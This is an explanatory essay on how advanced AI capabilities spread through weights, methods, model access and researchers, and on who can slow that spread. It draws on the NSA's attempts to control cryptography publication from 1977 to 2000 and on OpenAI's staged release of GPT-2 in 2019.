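# Limiting the spread of advanced AI capabilities through researchers and their institutions

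## How AI capabilities spread, and who can slow them

An advanced AI capability is something that a leading AI system can do and few others can, and that could cause serious harm if misused. Examples include mounting a sophisticated cyberattack and coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon. Private companies build most of the systems that come close to having such capabilities, but these companies still partly belong to a scientific field whose members expect one another to publish their methods and give away their software. When one laboratory develops a capability, others can usually match it before long. People who fear misuse have tried to slow this spread by turning to colleagues, employers, funders, conferences and governments, each of which can influence what researchers and institutions publish, release or share.

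In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) called the underlying worry an "information hazard", a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. The definition excludes lies and errors, which raise different problems. Bostrom left open how these risks compare with the benefits of the same information.

### What carries a capability

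A capability can spread from one group to another in five ways: through model weights, published methods, the mere knowledge that something is possible, access to a running model, and people who know how to do the work. Some of these are much easier to restrict than others.

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can run the model without its developer. For leading models the file probably takes up several terabytes, according to Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, which makes it awkward to steal but not impossible. A thief would gain the capability at once, without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training, and could then modify the model. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can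 download, and nobody can recall the weights once they are posted. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens weights to encryption software rather than to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because people can copy them instantly and inspectors have no physical object to check.

Published methods spread algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, reports that between 2012 and 2023 such insights halved the computing a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An insight is less immediately useful than a model's weights, but it helps its holder build successive models, while weights provide only one. The holder also needs chips, data and engineers, and without them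 can do little with the insight except perhaps sell it.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, describes how they usually release a new method. They train a model with some change to the standard approach, test it against similar models and write a paper. They then upload the code so that others can repeat the experiment, and the trained model so that others can check its performance. Any outsider who downloads this scientific evidence also gets a working AI system.

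Papers alone are a poorer guide to what improves a model. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined reports on 40 open-weight language models and found 73 claims to a new design or training method. The developers gave no comparison for 34 of those claims, and for another 20 they gave one in which they had also changed other things. A rival reading such a report learns what the developers did, but often not which part of it helped.

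Knowing that something is possible can help others achieve it, even if they don't know the method. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter from the early Cold War, argued that the one atomic secret the United States might have kept was that a bomb was possible at all. A scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is, in Wiener's words, "already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". The figure is rhetorical, but the knowledge does remove the risk of spending years on something that cannot work. Bostrom makes the same point about demonstrations, and adds that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable. AI companies can hardly keep such news secret, since they have to tell customers what their products do.

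Access to a running model is easier to control. A company can keep its weights and let customers query the model over the internet, so that they have the capability for as long as the company serves them. Customers can also train their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Toner told the Senate committee that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had attributed more than 16 million exchanges through over 24,000 accounts to three Chinese firms attempting distillation. The technique lets an imitator shorten or skip some stages of development, chiefly creating training data, but it does not produce a copy of the weights. Toner thought it unlikely to be the main reason that Chinese developers keep up.

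Capabilities also spread through people. Researchers often carry algorithmic secrets between companies and countries in their heads, as Toner also observed, and such a secret may take only a few sentences, or even one, to state. They carry tacit expertise too, the practical judgment that nobody has written down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may protect specific information but do not stop this expertise from moving when researchers change jobs. Because many published reports prove little, people may well matter more than papers in spreading capabilities among laboratories that already have the money and the chips.

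### One method, from a notebook to a rival lab

Suppose a researcher at a large AI company finds that showing a model its training text in a particular order cuts the cost of training by a third. This method is fictional, but it spreads the way real ones ordinarily do.

At first only the researcher knows of the idea, so only she can stop it from spreading, by dropping it or telling no one. She has little reason to do so. A proper test needs computing time, which the team lead allocates, so the lead learns of the idea too and can refuse the run, or approve it and limit knowledge of the result to a few people. That gets harder as the method proves useful, because the engineers who run the company's large training jobs must know the method to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that every additional employee who works with an insight adds to the risk of a leak. They also saw little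 link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. Experts at their workshop thought that the attention mechanism, which is central to most current language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

The researcher now drafts a paper. If the company practises prepublication review, in which an employer, funder or government checks a paper before it may appear, a reviewer can clear the draft, delay it, trim it or block it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a range of what can be disclosed, from basic results and insights through detailed results, code, datasets and trained networks to easy-to-use tools. The company might announce that the order of the text matters but withhold the order itself. That would hinder a weak imitator more than a strong one, who would at least know where to look.

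If a university group helped with the experiments under a government grant, the funder had its best chance to intervene before the work began, when it could attach conditions to the money, such as a right to see the manuscript first. Once the result exists, the funder's main threat is to withhold further funding. The conference that receives the paper can reject it, but authors often post their papers on a public preprint server at the same time, which Shevlane notes conferences generally tolerate. A rejection may therefore deny the authors some prestige but leave the text online. Once the paper is online, the authors can't control how other researchers use it either, and unless they hold a patent, they can ask only for a citation.

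The export authority, in the United States chiefly the Commerce Department, matters mostly before publication. It can require a licence before a company sends controlled technology abroad or, under the rule on deemed exports, shows it to a foreign colleague in the same office. Whether a training method counts as controlled technology depends on the wording of the rules. Research meant for open publication is mostly exempt under the fundamental research exclusion, so the authority usually can't control a method once a company decides to publish it.

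Suppose instead that the company blocks the paper, and a year later the researcher takes a job at a rival lab. Her old employment contract almost certainly still forbids her to disclose confidential information. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk), a law firm's advice to AI companies, describes disputes in which employers accuse departing staff of taking model-related secrets in their final days and going straight to a competitor. A court can examine the traces left by copied files, but knowledge mostly leaves none, and former employees may not even recognise that what they know is proprietary, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. The researcher could give the method away without stating it, just by suggesting at the right meeting that the order of the training text deserves a look. The rival might also find the method without her, if it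 saw the company cut its prices and guessed that training had become cheaper.

### Who holds which lever

The people and bodies along that route rely on four kinds of lever: peer norms, contracts, gatekeeping by funders and venues, and law.

Colleagues, co-authors and well-known figures in the field enforce peer norms. Researchers who break these norms lose standing, which in practice means fewer collaborators, invitations and job offers. Shevlane uses the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner's term "knowledge-control regime" for any arrangement that allots rights and duties over knowledge, and stresses that informal norms can form such a regime just as legal rules can. In AI the established norm favours release, so a researcher who withholds work may be the one who loses standing. Researchers expect one another to share code promptly, and those who have tried to change this have met resistance,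 as OpenAI did when it held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

Contracts give employers some control over staff and AI companies some control over customers. An employer can require staff to keep secrets, submit papers for review or get permission to travel, and can dismiss or sue those who don't comply. A company that rents out access to a model can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, and the American companies that detected distillation by Chinese firms treated it as such a breach. Bostrom mentions a gentler option, pay schemes that discourage employees from leaving. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so an employer cannot use one to restrain a stranger who has found the same method independently.

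Funders and venues are gatekeepers because they control the money and recognition that researchers want. Without going to court, they can refuse a grant or a place at a conference, and perhaps bar a researcher from applying or submitting again. Their influence is probably strongest over academics, who depend on grants and publications, and weakest over a rich company's staff, whose work continues whether or not a conference accepts the paper.

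Legislators, licensing agencies, prosecutors and courts can slow the spread through law, which carries the heaviest penalties. A wilful breach of US export controls can bring up to twenty years in prison. Theft of secrets is also a crime. In January 2026 a jury found a former Google employee guilty in what Toner described as the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Some proposals would go much further. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists steps authorities could take, including setting security rules for weights and algorithmic secrets, restricting access to a limited set of users, limiting open release, and requiring that models run only on specific hardware.

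US law is much weaker against an author who wants to publish her own work. A government ban on speech before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. Officials who cannot forbid a paper may still influence its author through a grant condition, a licence or a conversation with her employer, so the four levers often work together.

### Useful time, and its price

Few people in this debate think a restriction can contain a capability permanently. Wiener held that it is only a matter of time before any scientific secret spreads. The disagreement is over whether withholding gains useful time and how much it harms legitimate research.

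The diffusion lag is the time between one group gaining a capability and others gaining it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this lag for a group that lacks a model and could get an adequate substitute by several routes, including independent development, theft, leakage, distillation, access through intermediaries and a foreign or competing release. Each route has a constant yearly rate of success and is treated as independent of the others, so the rates add up to a total, λ, and the expected wait is 1/λ years. Commey's baseline for sophisticated adversaries is λ = 0.95, or a wait of about 1.05 years. If secrecy closed a route with a rate of 0.30, the wait would grow to 1/0.65, or about 1.54 years. The usefulness of those six extra months depends on what defenders do with them. The rates are assumed, not measured, so the example only illustrates the reasoning.

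Restriction also makes defenders wait. Commey gives ordinary defenders, such as the many independent maintainers of software, a rate of 0.70, which means a wait of about 1.43 years. Whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, restriction gives adversaries a head start on average. That alone does not justify release, because opportunistic wrongdoers have almost no other route to the capability and release would give them nearly all of it. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not skilled enough to discover it. A good part of the disagreement about time therefore comes from disagreement about which attackers to fear.

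Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ask what publication decision they would want the whole field to adopt, and set aside the common objection that one laboratory's silence achieves nothing because somebody else would soon publish the same result. That seems right as a test for a norm, but a single laboratory cannot use it to estimate how long its own silence would delay the result's spread.

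The harm to research is harder to measure. Part of it is the chilling effect, in which people abandon lawful work because they fear a restriction or cannot predict one, and abandoned work leaves few records to count. Another part is duplication. During the Second World War, three military projects that secrecy kept apart encountered the same type of integral equation. By Wiener's account, solving it for all three took the equivalent of three independent discoveries and caused a delay of at least six months to a year. Restrictions also harm users if *The Open-Weight Paradox* is right that, without other forms of governance, they push demand towards less transparent suppliers.

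Some of the dispute remains even when people agree on the facts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts on how to protect algorithmic insights, and the measures most damaging to productivity and collaboration proved highly controversial. Neither side generally denied the need for security or the drawbacks of strong security. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the drawbacks in a particular organisation.

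## The first attempt to control cryptography papers, 1977 to 2000

For about twenty years after 1950, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign governments' communications and protects those of the United States, had a near monopoly on American cryptography. Few people outside the agency published serious work on making or breaking codes. That changed around 1970, according to an internal history that NSA wrote in 1981 and later declassified. Banks began to worry about computer fraud, university researchers took up cryptography, and American companies began to build cipher machines for foreign governments and oil firms.

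Their most important result was public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford introduced in 1976. In older systems, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange encrypted messages. In a public-key system, each user publishes one key that anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and keeps a second key secret to decrypt those messages. The method relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody had found a quick way to recover the primes from their product. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used this difficulty to build a practical system in 1977.

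James Ellis of GCHQ, NSA's British counterpart, had conceived the same idea in secret in 1970. NSA's profile of Diffie, *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, treats the Stanford work as a coincidental and inadvertent disclosure of something both agencies considered classified. Secrecy had kept the idea from the public for about six years, until outsiders found it independently.

### The government's case

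Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explained why officials wanted to restrict cryptography papers. They worried that foreign governments might adopt published ciphers that NSA could not easily break, or learn from a paper that their own ciphers were weak. A paper might also help someone attack American codes, which the government could not replace quickly. Some of its encoding equipment dated from shortly after the Second World War, and NSA was designing machines to last until 2030.

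According to the internal history, NSA worried most that American mathematicians would educate the countries whose messages the agency read. Staff thought it possible, but less likely, that an academic would publish a way to break an American system. They also thought that some information of little use to the Soviet Union could be extremely valuable to less sophisticated countries. And they resented that NSA was spending tens of millions of dollars trying to learn about Soviet communications security, on which the Soviet Union published practically nothing, while Americans gave comparable information away.

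Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of NSA in 1977, argued this case in public. He told Congress that academics had so far published only ideas the government had already examined, but that people inside NSA worried about where the academics' work might lead in ten years. In a 1979 speech he said any limit on domestic publication should cover only a core of critical information. He also said the government should bear the burden of proof, a court should review its decisions, and anyone who lost money should receive compensation.

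Wallerstein pointed out that too much secrecy about cryptography could itself damage national security, because American businesses needed strong encryption to protect their data from foreign agents.

### Export law and the engineers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only a home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium that included several cryptography papers. He warned that prosecutors could use the Arms Export Control Act, passed in 1976, against both the institute and anyone who presented these papers. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) listed cipher devices alongside weapons and required a licence to export technical data about them. As with deemed exports today, this requirement also covered talks that foreigners heard inside the United States.

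The IEEE held the symposium anyway. Some professors presented their graduate students' papers so that the universities would give the work legal backing. The government took no action. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded in its 1978 *Unclassified Summary* that Meyer had acted alone.

Government lawyers doubted that the threat would survive in court. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the ITAR were unconstitutional insofar as they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed. The lawyers thought a requirement to submit papers for review might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) reports that the Justice Department never published this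 opinion and that Inman rejected it. Researchers learned of the opinion in February 1980, when a House subcommittee put it on the record.

That same month the State Department tried to clarify the rules. Authors needed no approval to publish in the United States, and basic theoretical research was exempt. But the rules still covered algorithms with an advanced cryptologic application, and researchers needed permission to disclose these to foreigners at a conference or in conversation. An author could therefore publish such an algorithm in a journal that foreigners could buy, yet risk breaking the law by explaining it to a visiting foreign colleague.

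### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave officials a stronger power, but only over people who applied for patents. Patent examiners compare every application with lists of sensitive fields that defence agencies supply. If an application matches, the agency reviews it. If the agency's head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order. The inventor then cannot obtain the patent, and faces up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine for describing the invention without permission. An inventor may appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation, but by 1980 no court had reviewed whether an order was justified.

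Most secrecy orders covered work by the government or its contractors. In fiscal year 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to defence agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of the applications placed under orders, 200 had arrived with security markings, which usually indicated government or contractor work. The other 43 had no markings.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received one such order in April 1978 for a device that protected computer data. Davida had no practical way to obey it, because the department secretary may already have sent the technical report to anyone who asked, and some of the material was in a grant proposal. The order also required Davida to name the people who had seen the material. Newspapers reported the story, and the Patent Office lifted the order on 15 June, after eight weeks. Inman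 called the order a bureaucratic error, because the material was already in the open literature, and set up a senior committee to check future requests.

At about the same time, three inventors in Seattle received a secrecy order on their inexpensive voice scrambler. The NSA's reviewers disagreed about the danger, and Inman approved the order because he thought doubtful cases should be decided in favour of national security. The order lasted about six months. Inman later complained that the inventors' publicists had used the NSA's interest to advertise the product, which supports Bostrom's warning about attempts at concealment.

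### The argument over Adleman's grant

The federal government provided nearly all the money for serious unclassified cryptography research, so NSA also tried to influence the agencies that funded it. In 1975 a researcher told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of American university science, that only NSA could legally fund such work. The foundation's lawyers found no such law. Two NSA officials made a similar claim when they visited NSF in April 1977. NSF staff agreed to send them cryptography proposals for technical comment, but refused to accept secret advice, which one of them described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why." Three weeks later an NSA official thanked them in writing for agreeing to consider the security implications of grants, and NSF had to correct the record.

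In August 1980 NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal, apparently the first time it had rejected work for reasons unrelated to merit. NSA wanted to pay for those parts. Inman called the next day to explain, but Adleman refused the agency's money because he feared that NSA might classify the results and cut off the funds if he objected. Rivest, whose proposal NSA also wanted to fund, worried that officials were stretching the definition of cryptography to cover basic computer science.

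NSF approved Adleman's grant in December on the condition that he immediately report any result that might need classification, let NSF review it before publication, and wait up to sixty days for a decision. MIT objected when NSF proposed the same wording for Rivest's grant, partly because the institute already sent its cryptography papers to NSA when it sent them to outside experts. Rivest's grant was approved in September 1981, after MIT and NSF had agreed on different wording. NSA had failed to take over the research, but the dispute gave the government a contractual right to see a researcher's results first, which neither export law nor the patent system provided.

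Some papers went unpublished without any formal procedure. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who helped found the journal *Cryptologia*, told the House subcommittee that NSA had kept three articles out of the journal in three years. Robert Morris of Bell Labs withdrew an accepted paper on an obsolete cipher machine after agency staff apparently visited. Scientists at Sandia, a government weapons laboratory, withdrew a paper they had offered on prime numbers after someone put pressure on their superiors. Deavours had voluntarily sent NSA his own 100-page study of how Polish mathematicians broke the German Enigma cipher before the war, and about three months later he got a call asking him not to publish it. He said he was willing to hold it back, "but I wanted a decent reason." This is one editor's account, but if it is right, private requests stopped more papers at a single journal than the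 warning about export law stopped at the IEEE symposium.

### The voluntary review

Inman wanted an agreed system. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980 with money from NSF. Its nine members included mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies, university administrators, NSA's general counsel and Davida. None of them sought security clearance. NSA's counsel asked the other members to accept on faith, at least provisionally, that publishing cryptography could sometimes endanger the country. In May the group voted 7–1 to consider a system of prior restraint, without deciding whether one was desirable. Deavours, who attended as an observer, complained that few members knew any cryptology and that some had worked as consultants for NSA.

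The group considered compulsory review but rejected it because members felt they could not judge the need for secrecy and expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. Denning's *Report of the Public Cryptography Study Group* presented the group's proposal to computer scientists in July 1981. NSA would consult the technical societies about which topics to cover, then invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. It would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as it could, any change, deletion or delay it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers would have to take part or follow the advice.

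By 1982 NSA had handled about 46 papers this way, in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. The agency saw security implications in two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those cases ended. He does not name the authors or describe any changes, so it is unclear whether the review removed something important or a few harmless sentences. The low figure is also hard to interpret because the scheme was voluntary, and researchers may have withheld their most sensitive papers or avoided sensitive topics altogether.

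Only Davida voted against the proposal, and he wrote a minority report opposing any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He had told Congress that with microprocessors, programmers could turn an almost abstract procedure into a working cipher machine overnight. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. No compulsory system followed, but his argument about basic research has held up better, since mathematicians who study hard computational problems are often studying what makes a good cipher.

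NSA was not entirely happy either. It mainly feared a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough that might slip through while the agency and a journal reviewed it at the same time. The nearest thing to a blockbuster, public-key cryptography, had already appeared in 1976, and the agency had not fully recognised its importance. In 1981 the internal history was still describing it as slow, clumsy and open to impersonation, and NSA was not yet prepared to accept it as "a wave of the future". It later became a foundation of secure internet commerce. A reviewer who can misjudge a discovery that badly will probably also struggle to choose which papers to hold back.

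### The Corson report and NSDD-189

Other scientists had begun to face the same controls. In February 1980 the Commerce Department made the organisers of a California conference on computer memory withdraw their invitations to Soviet and East European scientists, and required other foreigners to promise not to pass on unpublished information. The National Academies recounted in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that officials applied the limits on technical data to academic research at open meetings inside the United States.

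In 1982 a National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined whether open science was helping the Soviet military. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, usually called the Corson report, included Wallerstein's study as an appendix. The panel found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open scientific communication. The panel thought the United States would gain more from staying ahead, which it called "security by accomplishment", than from secrecy.

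The panel wanted no restrictions on most university research, and classification for the small part that clearly needed secrecy. It also allowed for a narrow grey area between the two, limited to technologies that met four conditions. The technology had to be developing quickly, with little time between the science and its use. It had to have direct military applications, or civilian and military uses that depended on production techniques. Transferring it had to be likely to give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term. And the United States had to be the only source, unless the other sources controlled it just as tightly. A government funder of such work could ask to see manuscripts and have sixty days to request changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

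President Reagan set a simpler rule in September 1985, when he issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). If national security required control over the results of federally funded fundamental research, the government was to use classification. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as opposed to proprietary research and industrial development. Where possible, agencies must decide whether to classify a project before they fund it. They may not restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. statutes".

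For universities, the directive removed much of the uncertainty that had troubled Davida and Adleman. An official who wanted secrecy now had to say so openly, preferably before the research was done, and could not rely on the vague category of "unclassified but sensitive" work. But the directive had two large gaps. Export laws still applied because they were statutes, and the directive's definition did not cover research that a company paid for itself and kept private.

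### Source code in court

By the 1990s the main dispute was over encryption software, which people could both read as text and run to encrypt messages. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP reached the internet in 1991 and soon spread abroad. Federal investigators examined a possible export violation for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The State Department let people export a printed book of encryption code freely but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk. Phil Karn, an engineer, challenged that distinction in court, and a federal judge in Washington ruled for the government in 1996.

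As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein developed an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish both a paper about it and the source code, the version of a program that humans read and write. The State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, and Marilyn Patel, a district judge in California, held in 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In later rulings she found that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint.

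In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one, because officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, faced no firm deadline, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The ruling covered only source code that cryptographers used to express scientific ideas, and the judges did not hold that all software is speech. The full court later decided to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed the rules, and Patel dismissed the suit in 2003 after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein.

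Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that code is mainly functional. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that ruling in *Junger v. Daley*. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also held that the government may regulate what code does if the regulation serves a substantial interest, which could include national security, and restricts no more speech than necessary. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met this test.

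The two cases are therefore weaker precedents than people often suppose. They made it risky for the government to require a licence before a scientist could publish code. Neither left a binding ruling that the encryption rules were unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court never took up the question. The cases also did not concern AI model weights, which people can run but can hardly read.

### The export rules, and what the controls achieved

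The government was much more successful at restricting products than papers. In the early 1990s American companies could readily export mass-market software only if it used keys of about 40 bits. A key is a string of ones and zeros, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. There are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys, and 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys. In 1997 a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit cipher in three and a half hours with a network of about 250 computers. Browser makers sold a stronger version at home than abroad, and software firms complained that foreign competitors didn't face the same limits.

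In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper Chip, which would have offered strong encryption while letting the government hold keys to decrypt messages when authorised. The computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually gave up the plan. In late 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department, which began to let companies export 56-bit encryption if they promised to build in a way of recovering keys. Commerce dropped that condition in 1998. In January 2000 it let companies export retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and let authors post publicly available source code if they notified the government. Castro (2026) writes in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the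 limits NSA was weighing in December 2026 could be the most significant American controls on cryptographic research since the 1990s.

The recorded delays to research were mostly short. Davida lost eight weeks, the scrambler's inventors could not speak freely for about six months, Adleman's grant was uncertain for about four months, and *Cryptologia* lost a few articles. Public-key cryptography came out on its authors' own schedule. By contrast, the export rules kept encryption weak in mass-market American software sold abroad for most of the 1990s. Companies selling products depended on the government's permission more than professors publishing papers did, and NSA knew this. In its 1981 history, the agency wrote that commercial equipment was not its biggest problem, because export controls already applied to such equipment and firms had little wish to publish their methods. It considered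 its leverage over academics "rather limited".

The controls probably caused only part of that delay. Years after the government had published an encryption standard for anyone to use, NSA saw that customers were not rushing to buy encryption equipment, perhaps because they did not feel threatened. The intelligence NSA gained from the controls is even harder to estimate. Inman told Congress that the House intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which American publications had cost the country vital information, but said he could not describe them in public.

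## The staged release of GPT-2 and the norms that followed

OpenAI, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. No government had asked it to do so, whereas in the cryptography dispute officials had tried to stop researchers from publishing.

GPT-2 writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Given two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote several coherent paragraphs in the style of a news report, featuring an invented biologist. This coherence was new. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern remembered searching a dialogue model's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence.

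### Four models in nine months

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 in four sizes. In February it released only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters (individual weights), and some code for generating text. It withheld the three larger models, the training data and the training code. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that staff feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts and spam. Staff called the decision an experiment and said they were not sure it was right.

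The plan to release the rest in steps came later. In May OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter model, with a large set of sample outputs from all four models, and began to call its approach "staged release". It released the 774-million-parameter model on 20 August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November.

Shevlane interviewed 42 members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021 and reconstructed how OpenAI reached the decision. Staff had played with GPT-2 throughout its development and grew more worried as it improved. One senior employee used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and posted the results for colleagues. In January 2019, Google researchers described a related system and called writing long, realistic articles an exciting application. OpenAI's staff concluded that other laboratories would soon release similar models in the usual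 way, and they wanted to draw attention to the risks first. They also meant the decision to be symbolic, because they expected that the field would one day need to withhold something much more dangerous.

### What the tests found

OpenAI gave four outside groups access to the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to judge news stories that GPT-2 had written. In one early group, 72 per cent found them credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. A later study used samples that had not been hand-picked and scored credibility out of ten. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.

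The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts, and they produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector missed most of it. The other two groups, at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, studied bias and detection.

The partners' contract resembled the condition on Leonard Adleman's grant in 1980. They had to show OpenAI any manuscript thirty days before submitting it and needed its approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

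OpenAI also monitored online forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to press coverage, but no sign that those discussing it had the skill to do it. By November they had found no misuse and no code written for that purpose. They conceded that they could not see what states or sophisticated criminals were doing, and they knew that several governments had experimented with the model. The monitoring therefore provides fair evidence that amateurs were not rushing to misuse GPT-2, but almost none about the groups best able to run a disinformation campaign.

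### How outsiders caught up

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some of them also limited their releases. Hugging Face, a company known for open-source AI, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli firm AI21 thought the danger of fake news was exaggerated but followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue.

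Others adopted only part of this approach. In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model built to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. The team published the training code but didn't post the largest model online, instead emailing it to researchers who asked. Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, told Shevlane that he vetted them by searching for their names on Google.

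In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on it and used around $43,000 worth of computing time that Google had given him. OpenAI's head of policy called him and described how propagandists might use the model, but this swayed him only a little. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of superintelligent AI, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that laboratories needed a norm that let them take their time with a model they were unsure about. Leahy immediately changed his mind and did not release the model. His model turned out to be much weaker than OpenAI's.

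Two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did publish their 1.5-billion-parameter model on 22 August, two days after OpenAI noted that nobody had yet released one of that size. They too had free computing from Google, worth about $500,000. Gokaslan said they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could do the same for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, a slightly larger model that let users choose the style of the text.

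The staged release therefore kept a model of this quality off the public internet for about six months. A close substitute had been available to anyone for more than ten weeks when OpenAI released its own model. Shevlane calls this a partial success, which seems fair, but the secrecy also helped produce the copies. The Grover team had asked for access and found OpenAI's terms too restrictive for their research. The Brown students had originally wanted to study GPT-2, not copy it. Leahy said the mystique made the project more attractive. Google's cloud-computing team also had a commercial reason to help them all, because researchers who trained large models on Google's chips would probably keep using them.

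### When publication helps attackers more

Much of the argument over GPT-2 relied on ideas from software security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", the term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics replied that secrecy protects nobody and that defenders need to study the attack. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their 2020 paper partly to show that these lessons may not apply to AI.

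They compare how much a publication would help people who want to cause harm with how much it would help people trying to prevent it. How much it helps attackers depends first on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. The second factor is whether they could use it. That depends on whether they would read and understand the research, how much money and skill they would still need, and whether they could turn defensive work, such as the design of a detector, into a better attack.

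The same two factors apply to defenders, who gain little from being told what they already know. How much the knowledge helps them also depends on how many extra people will look for a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

For an ordinary software flaw, the answers mostly favour disclosure. Attackers may well find the flaw themselves, and programmers can usually write a patch within weeks that removes the problem completely and installs automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 Matt Blaze showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key and a supply of blanks. There was no cheap fix, because owners would have had to replace their locks by hand, and locksmiths called the publication irresponsible. The case for disclosure is weaker still in nuclear engineering, because the blueprint of a centrifuge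 does not help anyone defend against a nuclear weapon.

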